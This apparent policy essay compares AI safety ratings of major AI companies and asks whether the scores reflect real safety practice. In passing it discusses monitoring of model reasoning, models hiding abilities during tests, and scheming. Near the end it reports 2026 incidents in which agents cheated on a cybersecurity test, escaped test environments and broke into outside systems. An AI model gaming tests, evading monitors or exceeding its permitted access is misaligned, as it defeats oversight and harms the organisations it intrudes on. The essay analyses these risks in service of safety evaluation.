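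The scores had not begun to converge by July 2026, although five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Among the eight companies in both of the latest editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19. xAI's score fell even though it was one of the five. This is only weak evidence against the view that the scores mainly measure documentation, because three of the five already had among the highest scores and the companies that publish least were not publishing more.

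Later editions could be hard to interpret too. The American laws apply to large developers, and some of the lowest-scoring companies may fall outside them. Documents that go only to the EU's AI Office won't help an outside rater. Companies may also write just enough to comply. The institute's reviewers warn that the laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously. Raters may also raise their standards as companies publish more, as Stanford researchers did in 2025, which could keep scores low even as disclosure improves.

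The Illinois audits could provide better evidence than the published summaries. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that writes a lot. Alaga and colleagues recommend regular audits because outsiders can't easily find out whether a company has carried out its framework. Raters can use this evidence only if they have access to the auditors' findings.

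## The case that even the best companies lack the methods

If even the best companies lack the methods, the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's scores matters less than how low Anthropic's own score is. This argument assumes that the largest risks come from future models that could escape their developers' control, and that nobody has an adequate method for preventing this. Someone who worries more about criminals misusing today's models could accept that nobody can control a superhuman AI and still care mostly about the differences between companies' scores, because ordinary safeguards do some good against criminals.

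### The Existential Safety grades

The Existential Safety domain of the AI Safety Index, which covers future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, is the most relevant to this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

Copying the leaders would achieve much less in Existential Safety than in Governance and Accountability. Anthropic's B in Governance and Accountability is worth 3.0 points out of a possible 4.3, so a company with no points could make up about 70% of its shortfall by matching Anthropic. The leaders' D+ in Existential Safety is worth only 1.3 points, so matching them would make up about 30%.

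The top-rated companies' small lead comes mostly from their efforts to find a safety method. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". The three scored higher because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers.

Some of the failing companies could improve without a breakthrough. Reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and they described the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". Hiring a safety team or supporting outside research is a choice about money and staff, so part of the difference between an F and a D+ comes from companies not using known safety measures.

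Reviewers also harshly criticized the leading companies. Several described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

In its summary, the institute calls efforts at four companies "entirely inadequate", including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on loss of control. But in the detailed findings, the phrase comes from one reviewer, who was describing only Anthropic's plan, so it is weak evidence of what the whole panel thought about the other companies.

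### Doubts about the main technical approaches

Reviewers also questioned whether the leading companies' research could solve the problem. One criticised reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which might reveal that a model is planning to deceive people. The reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", that interpretability addresses most problems but not all, and that it leaves out the setting in which people use the model.

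Detecting deception could prevent harm even without a way to fix it, if the company then withdrew the model. The value of interpretability depends partly on what a company will do about a bad result, and the leading companies have weakened their promises to pause. The objection that interpretability misses some problems is harder to answer, since a single undetected failure in a very capable model could be enough to cause a disaster.

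A reviewer also doubted alignment, which means training a model to act as people intend, as a primary strategy. The reviewer said alignment was arguably working "too well" in cases of suicide, psychosis and hacking. A chatbot that agrees with everything a distressed user says, or writes attack code for a hacker, is giving the user what they asked for. Developers could fairly reply that this is a failure of alignment, because they never intended their models to do it, but they would still have to train a model to please its users only when it should.

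The panel was also sceptical of chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check this text for signs of a harmful plan. The Future of Life Institute quotes the criticism that this is "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method" presented as if it revealed how the model really reasons. If a model can act for reasons it doesn't write down, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the model is safe. Text that openly describes a plan to deceive would still be a useful warning, so monitoring could catch some dangerous models.

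These are brief expert judgements, and the institute cites no experiments alongside them. They are good evidence that experts disagree about whether the methods are adequate, but they don't show that the methods will fail.

### Weaknesses that all companies share

If nobody has a method for something, every company should score badly on it. SaferAI's marks for the twelve safety frameworks could reveal such cases. But companies may also all neglect something easy, so low marks across the industry don't prove that no method exists.

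The table shows some of the weakest areas that Stelling and colleagues found. They did not sort them by what is missing, so the last column is open to dispute:

| What the framework should contain | Marks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings | All 0% | A decision |
| Outside advice on how much risk to accept | Nearly all 0%, highest 10% | A decision |
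| Use of red-teaming findings in the company's models of how harm could occur | All 10% or lower | A decision |
| A central risk function | Nine at 0%, highest 50% | A decision |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk | Nine at 0%, the rest no higher than 10% | Mostly a decision |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | All 10% or lower | A decision and research |
| A risk tolerance that combines probability and severity | All 10% or lower | Mostly research |
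| Measures against loss of control | Median 6%, highest 30% | Mostly research |

#### Gaps that need a decision

A central risk function is a team that coordinates all of a company's work on AI risk. NVIDIA got 50% because its framework mentions risk management teams with the authority to intervene, though it doesn't spell out their roles. Setting up such a team takes staff and a budget, but no scientific discovery.

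Promising not to interfere with outside findings would be even easier. A company worried that testers might publish trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon could keep the right to remove those details while promising to leave the testers' conclusions alone.

Companies could also start looking for new kinds of risk now, using published methods. The search might miss something important, and better methods would help, but most of the frameworks don't commit to any search.

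#### Gaps that need research

A company might set a numerical target for its safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeeding. With existing methods, it could run a fixed set of attacks and publish the success rate. But it may not yet be able to justify 1% as safe enough, because that requires knowing how closely the test attacks resemble real ones and how much harm successful attacks could do.

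A risk tolerance has the same problem on a larger scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led survey, gives examples of such tolerances from older industries. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

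An AI company could write down a similar number, but without a way to estimate the probability of a disaster, no one could tell whether a model met it. Companies mostly use thresholds for dangerous abilities instead. These can show that a model makes some harm possible, but they often leave out other factors in the risk, such as how many people would try to misuse the model.

The need for research is clearest for loss of control. SaferAI wants a company to explain how it would show that a highly capable model is safe. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument the company could make: the model is unable to cause the harm, other controls would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they lack dangerous abilities, and they may learn to hide those abilities during tests or get around the controls.

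The frameworks contain little on how to deal with this. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for models at its highest level of misalignment risk. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case for safety, but gave no plan for doing so. OpenAI listed properties that a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, without giving measurable thresholds.

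#### What the sorting does to the two readings

Missing knowledge can't explain everything that the best current safety frameworks lack, because they also lack easy promises that no company has made. Low ratings for even the best practices across companies therefore aren't enough to prove that companies lack the methods to do better.

Even when a company scores below the best mark any company received, the shortfall doesn't always mean it left a known safety measure unused. OpenAI's list of model properties earned it 50% on the criterion about evidence that a company's measures against loss of control work, the highest mark of any company. Another company could copy the list and get the same mark, but neither would know how to make a model with those properties.

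Most measures in the table mainly require a decision to adopt them, but the number of measures is a poor guide to the amount of risk. A central risk team would not make up for having no way to control a dangerous model. Some of the easy measures could still help with the hard problems. For example, if outside testers could publish freely, researchers everywhere would learn sooner which safeguards fail.

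### Where agreed methods are missing

Ziosi and colleagues looked for open problems at each step of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They labelled each problem according to whether experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, whether AI practice fits poorly with established risk management, or whether companies are failing to apply something that experts already agree on. Counting the labels for the first four steps gives this:

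| Step | No consensus | Poor fit with established methods | Poor application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identifying risks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysing risks | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Deciding whether risks are acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 10 | 30 |

A lack of consensus is close to a knowledge gap, and five of the six problems of this kind are in risk analysis. SaferAI's peer ceiling is also lowest for risk analysis and evaluation. The two studies share authors, including Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Robert Trager, who also co-wrote the survey, is on the AI Safety Index's panel.

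The survey helps explain why nobody can yet check whether a model meets a numerical risk tolerance. A company would first have to find out what its model can do, but its testers may give the model less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in a prompt can also alter the results, and very capable models might undermine the tests.

The company would then have to work out what a test score implies about real-world harm. Most tests examine one model in isolation, but harm may involve many people and several AI systems. The company would also need to know how well its safeguards work, but many are too new to have a track record. Finally, it would have to combine all this into an estimate of how likely a disaster is, with little or no historical data on the worst cases. An error at any point could make the final estimate meaningless.

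The fourteen problems of poor fit are harder to assign to either gap. One concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Other industries have long used them, so AI companies have examples to copy. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety when a technology changes quickly. Until companies have tried the method on advanced AI and outsiders have checked the results, it will be unclear whether companies lack the will to use it or lack a version that works.

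The ten problems of poor application support the adoption reading. For instance, companies often set danger thresholds without a safety margin for errors in their tests. They also compare a new model's risk with different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last one, total risk can rise slowly and unnoticed.

The survey describes partly effective methods for mitigation, the final step. Filtering the training data can apparently keep a model from learning some complex scientific subjects, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Machine unlearning, which is meant to remove abilities after training, suppresses them in most situations, but attackers can bring them back. Training a model on human approval can teach it to flatter users, which supports the reviewer's complaint about models that are too eager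 to please. Companies that don't use these methods could reduce some risks by adopting them, but they would still lack reliable protection against a determined attacker.

The counts don't measure how serious each problem is. The authors also caution that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to describe them. They left out risk governance and security, where AI companies can borrow the most from other industries, so the survey probably makes missing methods look more common than they are across risk management as a whole. Even so, only a fifth of the problems in the first four steps come from a lack of consensus.

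### A strict yardstick in a young field

One reply to the knowledge reading is that any young field would score badly against standards from nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural because AI companies have had so little time to develop their practices.

That AI safety is a young field is a good reply to anyone who treats low marks as proof of negligence. An aircraft builder in 1910 would have failed a modern airline inspection even after taking every precaution known at the time. But his passengers were still in danger, because nobody yet knew how to build a safer plane. Similarly, the field's youth can explain why a careful AI company scores low, but the company still lacks the knowledge to make its systems safer.

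A better objection is that the standard is stricter than the danger requires. A company may not need the methods of a nuclear operator if its models can't yet cause a catastrophe. This objection applies especially to the Existential Safety grades, which concern future systems. A D+ in that category doesn't mean that Anthropic or OpenAI has lost control of its current models.

But the companies will need adequate methods before they build those systems, and the reviewers fear that development is moving too fast for the methods to be ready in time. Their complaint that the leaders have no explicit strategy also doesn't depend on a comparison with aviation. Even a young company without decades of safety records can explain what it would do if its next model were too capable for its existing controls.

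## Whether different raters agree

If safety ratings measure a real quality of AI companies, raters who work independently should rank the companies in roughly the same order, even if they use different scales.

Agreement between raters can also mislead. If they borrow from each other or all read the same company documents, they could agree on a wrong rating.

### Two rankings of five companies

Here are the scores of the five companies that appear in both SaferAI's study and the AI Safety Index, with each company's rank among the five in brackets:

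| Company | SaferAI study | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 1.10 (5) | 1.32 (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It equals 1 − 6S / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks.

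In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have the same rank in the Index as at SaferAI. Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, each moving by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one rank and Meta differs by two. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) put the five companies in the same order as in December, so the summer correlation is also 0.7.

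Agreement between raters on the order of only five companies doesn't prove much. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways. Only the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 4% of the time (5 in 120). Fourteen of the 120 orders have a correlation of at least 0.7, so unrelated rankings would reach that level about 12% of the time.

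Small differences in score also change the correlation a lot. It is lower for the December edition mainly because xAI scored 0.07 points higher than Meta. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind two more points, the correlation with the July 2026 Index would be a perfect 1.

We could include the other four companies in the Index by assuming that SaferAI would give zero to a company without a framework. The correlation across all nine companies for July 2026 is then about 0.85. Much of that correlation only shows that both raters would mark a company down for not publishing a framework, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

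### How much the raters share

The Future of Life Institute's ratings aren't independent of SaferAI's, because the institute takes its Safety Frameworks indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. In the Existential Safety domain, the institute also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, and adds newer research and companies that AI Lab Watch doesn't cover.

An earlier edition had even closer links to SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a July evidence sheet, scores companies in percentages on criteria that match SaferAI's. Anthropic gets 75% for its executive risk officer and the other four companies get 0%. All the governance totals are within seven points of those in SaferAI's later study, so the two sets of scores probably come from the same line of research. A reviewer who read the sheet would have seen these scores before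 choosing a grade.

The raters are connected in other ways too. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for a claim about the hacking abilities of an xAI model. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, also co-wrote the 2023 review that scored companies against British government practices.

This direct sharing can't explain all of the agreement. Safety Frameworks makes up only a sixth of the overall score in the Index, and dropping it would leave the five companies in the same order. Even within that domain, the reviewers departed from SaferAI's ranking, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so the reviewers may have been responding to new text.

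The raters' reliance on public documents is a bigger problem. They would tend to agree even if their scores mainly measured what companies document rather than which safety measures companies use, so their agreement does little to show which of the two the scores measure.

### AI Lab Watch on Google DeepMind and Meta

Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch because he worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic a score of 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and xAI 3%.

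Among these five companies, the correlation with SaferAI's ranking is 0.7. With the Index it is 0.8 for December 2025 and 0.9 for July 2026. All three raters put Anthropic first, but they disagree sharply about Google DeepMind and Meta. The two are one point apart at SaferAI and 16 points apart at AI Lab Watch. (SaferAI's study quotes a slightly different score for Google DeepMind, 20%.)

AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, so we can work out where the 16 points come from:

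| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

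(Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while it works around their safety measures to gain power.)

Risk assessment and safety research account for 11.5 points of the gap, or about 70%. Both categories cover work that a company has already done, such as testing its models or publishing research. SaferAI gives credit for this work only if the company's framework commits it to continuing the work. Stelling and colleagues explain the different rankings in a similar way and conclude that the assessments complement each other.

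That's a reasonable defence of both raters, but it weakens any claim that they measure a single quality called safety. A customer comparing how much care Google DeepMind and Meta take would reach a different answer depending on whether the customer gave more weight to promises or to published work.

AI Lab Watch's numbers also depend heavily on one person's judgement. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said he did not feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, it displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

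A more recent assessment from the University of California, Berkeley adds little to the comparison, because eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports no scores or ranking from it. According to the article, the Berkeley team assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 against high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. It found that the companies aligned with these practices to varying degrees and called for stronger documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release.

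The team may have ranked companies against the practices in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), published the year before. If so, the team started from a general standard for managing AI risks, which would make its ranking a useful check on SaferAI's.

### Why one rater's best score is 82% and another's is 34%

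The raters agree much less about how good the best company is. Anthropic came first in all four scorings, but its score ranged from 27% at AI Lab Watch to 82% in the 2023 review. SaferAI gave it 34%, and its score of 2.66 in the Index is 62% of the maximum.

Most of the difference between 82% and 34% comes from the use of different standards. In October 2023, six companies released safety policies at the British government's request, on the same day the government published its list of 42 practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared each policy with the list. They gave a policy 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it may have met and 0 for each it didn't meet, for a maximum of 84.

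Some of the practices were easy to meet. For example, all six companies met the one that asked them to conduct research to advance AI safety. The reviewers thought the government might have written that practice too broadly. SaferAI's criteria include things that hardly any AI company has tried, such as a risk tolerance that combines probability and severity.

The marking scales also differ. Suppose a company mentions every subject on a rater's list but gives almost no detail. The 2023 reviewers might have marked each practice "maybe", for a total of 50%. SaferAI gives 10% for a minimal reference, so the company would score 10% overall.

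AI Lab Watch is stricter still in some categories. For security, it asks companies to prepare to protect their models even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Google DeepMind scored highest on this, at 5%.

We therefore can't infer from one rater's percentage what share of the available safety measures a company uses. A reader could conclude from the 82% alone that Anthropic had little left to adopt, or from the 34% alone that it had skipped two thirds of what it should do.

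Raters agree more on the relative differences between companies than on the scores themselves, but those differences also vary. In 2023 Anthropic's score was 1.7 times Meta's. SaferAI scored Anthropic 1.6 times as high as Meta, and AI Lab Watch scored it more than five times as high.

The companies' order also differed between raters. SaferAI's study includes all six companies from the 2023 review, but the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings is only about 0.3. Microsoft was joint second in the 2023 review and joint last of the six in SaferAI's study, while Meta went from last to third.

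Some of that is probably real change. In 2023 only Anthropic had published a framework, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took marks off Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft for not having their own. By the time of SaferAI's study, all six had one. Some of the 2023 marks may also have come from a misunderstanding. Anthropic lost most of its points on controls for training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users.

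### What corporate sustainability ratings can teach

Rating agencies also disagree in their ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

Credit ratings, by comparison, have a correlation of 99%. Berg and colleagues explain that creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability that a borrower will default, and that companies have long reported their finances under shared standards. ESG has neither advantage. AI safety also lacks them, since raters have no agreed definition of a safe company and developers still have a lot of freedom over what they publish.

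Five companies are too few to tell from the 0.7 and 0.9 whether AI raters agree more than ESG agencies do. Berg and colleagues had hundreds of companies, and they used scores rather than ranks.

The ESG study is more useful for explaining why raters disagree. Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope (38%): the agencies cover different subjects. One might include lobbying and another leave it out.
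- Measurement (56%): the agencies cover the same subject but use different indicators. To judge how a company treats its workers, one might count how many leave and another how many sue.
- Weight (6%): the agencies disagree about how much each subject matters.

Nobody can calculate such percentages reliably for AI ratings with so few companies, but the raters disagree in all three ways.

#### Scope

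The raters appear to disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta mostly because they cover different things. AI Lab Watch counts research and completed tests, while SaferAI doesn't. The Index covers still more subjects, including user privacy and military work, so a company could gain points there by protecting user data better without changing its SaferAI score.

#### Measurement

AI Lab Watch and the Index both rate how companies share information, but they use different indicators. AI Lab Watch rates companies on what they reveal about incidents, risks and their models' abilities. The Index's reviewers also considered factors such as system prompts and whether the company had answered the survey. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave both companies a C for Information Sharing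 in the Index.

This kind of disagreement is hard to settle. Two raters could agree on a list of subjects and still rank the companies differently.

#### Weight

Category weights make less difference. If AI Lab Watch weighted its seven categories equally, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 15%, and Meta and xAI 4% each. The order would be the same, except that the last two would tie.

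Google DeepMind would pass Meta in SaferAI's ratings if risk treatment made up a third of the overall score instead of a quarter, but no weighting could put it far ahead. Risk treatment is the only one of the four dimensions in which Google DeepMind leads Meta, and it leads by seven points. Its overall lead therefore could not exceed seven points, which is less than half its lead over Meta at AI Lab Watch.

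For the Index, no one outside can separate weight from measurement, since the reviewers choose their own weights and keep their grades confidential.

#### One impression of a company

Berg and colleagues also found that if an agency gives a company a high score in one category, it is more likely to give that company high scores in the others. They call this a rater effect. It explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and category being scored.

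Such an effect could explain a pattern in the July 2026 Index. Among the five companies that both the Index and SaferAI rate, none gets a better letter grade in any of the Index's six domains than a company ranked above it overall. In SaferAI's ratings, the order changes from one dimension to another. OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic in two of the four dimensions, and xAI is ahead of Amazon on risk identification but far behind it on risk treatment.

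The steadier order in the Index may be correct, since a company that takes safety seriously could do well in every domain. But the reviewers know which company they are grading, and a reviewer who admires Anthropic may read an unclear passage about its governance more kindly. SaferAI's researchers also know which companies they are grading, but they mark 65 narrow criteria and publish a reason for each mark, which leaves less room for a general impression of the company to influence the marks. The Future of Life Institute could test for this effect by giving some reviewers evidence on a single domain with the company's name removed, although an expert would probably still recognise some of the companies.

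Ratings can be useful even when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores still contain some information, especially about stock returns. They oppose making all agencies use one standard, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place and help companies manipulate it. If AI safety had a single official scorecard, a company could likewise write its framework to match the checklist, and there would be no rater with a different checklist to notice.

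## Whether higher-rated companies behave more safely

The ratings would be more useful if high-scoring companies also kept their promises, built models that behave better and had fewer accidents. There is some evidence on each point, and part of it favours the higher-rated companies, but much less clearly than the scores do.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the sixteen companies kept their commitments.

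The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company got a point for an indicator if the researchers found public documents, up to the end of 2024, showing that it had met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon tied at 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also lead the July 2026 AI Safety Index, in the same order except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

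Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies. This commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three, and eleven companies satisfied none.

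At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so this could be an adoption gap. But the eleven companies that scored zero don't necessarily leave their weights unprotected. A company may say little about its security to avoid helping thieves, and Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models.

The study has the same weakness as the safety ratings, because it also relies on public disclosures. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published about themselves, not leaks or press reports. They acknowledge that this lets companies control their own scores. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and received no credit.

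The scoring could also be too generous. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what the companies did. All sixteen reported what their models can do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

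### When conduct and promises differ

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept a promise to publish information. In Seoul, xAI agreed to publish its models' capabilities and limitations. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card or any results from tests for dangerous abilities, and published a card only in August. xAI may have run the tests before the release, but customers had the model for weeks before outsiders could read the results.

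The rating that SaferAI gave xAI that July couldn't reflect the missing card, because it covered only the company's framework.

Whistleblowing is another area where a company's conduct can undermine its policy. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but also found that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company, and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would probably pay more attention to how Meta had treated earlier critics than to its written policy.

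OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy, but in October 2026 it fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If they are, the policy will protect fewer people than its text suggests.

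According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Giving up a contract is better evidence of a company's priorities than a written policy, which a company can publish while giving up little.

But the same episode shows that a developer may know little about what customers do with its model, and so can hardly verify that they respect its limits. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He also maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

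The institute concludes that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages don't match how the companies do business or what they say about legislation. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This raises doubts about the institute's own Index, since many of its indicators concern such commitments. Two of the three companies are also near the top of the ranking, so a high ranking doesn't guarantee that a company's conduct matches its public statements.

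### Do their models behave better?

The Current Harms domain of the Index is the best place to look for differences in how models behave, because it relies most on test scores and recorded events.

If higher-rated companies build better-behaved models, their Current Harms grades should rise and fall with their other grades. This table converts the July 2026 letter grades to numbers:

| Company | Current Harms | Information Sharing | Average of the five domains other than Current Harms |
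|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

Across all nine companies, the Pearson correlation between Current Harms and Information Sharing, calculated from grades rather than ranks, is 0.79. Companies that disclose more tend to have models that the reviewers judge to be better behaved.

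But most of that correlation comes from the three leaders, which have good grades in both domains. Among the other six, the correlation is only 0.28. With so few companies, it would have to be above about 0.8 to be unlikely to result from chance.

The result is similar if we compare Current Harms with the average of the other five domains. The correlation is 0.74 for all nine companies and 0.05 for the lowest six. Meta, for example, averages well above Z.ai and Alibaba in the other domains, but it got a D- in Current Harms while they each got a C-.

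Meta's grade there may be misleading, because reviewers had no safety-test scores for its model and could have marked the company down for missing evidence instead of bad behaviour. But leaving Meta out raises the correlation among the low-rated companies only from 0.05 to 0.23. The ratings may separate the three leaders from the other companies, but they are very weak evidence of which of the others have better-behaved models.

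#### The halo effect

Even the correlation of 0.79 may be too high because of a halo effect, in which raters with a good general impression of a company give it higher marks in every category. This seems to happen in ESG ratings.

The institute doesn't reveal who graded which domain, so the same reviewers may have graded both. Grades based on test scores depend less on reviewers' judgment, but reviewers still decide which scores are good and how much they count. Comparing companies' raw test scores with their Information Sharing grades would avoid most of this problem.

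The domains also overlap. Reviewers judge three Current Harms indicators (user privacy, watermarking and protection against fine-tuning) partly from what companies say about themselves. A company that publishes more could therefore gain points in both domains without changing its models.

#### Safety or general ability

Higher-rated companies' models could also do well on safety tests because they are more capable in general. The Center for AI Safety's tests, for instance, partly measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A more capable model may also be better at distinguishing a request for help with poisoning someone from a question about which household chemicals are dangerous. In that case, a company could improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model.

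The grades suggest that ability isn't the whole explanation. When the institute chose the companies, it singled out DeepSeek as lacking a top-ten model, which implies that xAI had one. Yet xAI failed Current Harms, while DeepSeek got a D-. A better test would compare models of roughly equal ability from different companies.

Good test results don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere either. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate when researchers test groups of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) instead of single models.

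One of the Index's reviewers called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". For example, it leaves out much of what could go wrong when people rely on a chatbot for months or when an agent has access to real computer systems.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, a month after the Index's evidence cutoff, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also got out of test environments it had meant to seal off and entered outside organizations' real systems. Google and Meta have also acknowledged unauthorized access by their agents, but these cases are much less well documented.

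These four companies have the highest scores in the Index. OpenAI may also have had many more incidents than the well-known Hugging Face break-in. California is suing the company, and the attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Someone who judged companies only by their break-ins might conclude that the Index has its ranking upside down. There are several reasons not to.

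Breaking into another organization's computers takes considerable skill. A company whose agents can't do it will have no such incidents on its record, however careless its staff are. The leading companies generally have more capable models, which can cause accidents that other companies' models can't yet cause.

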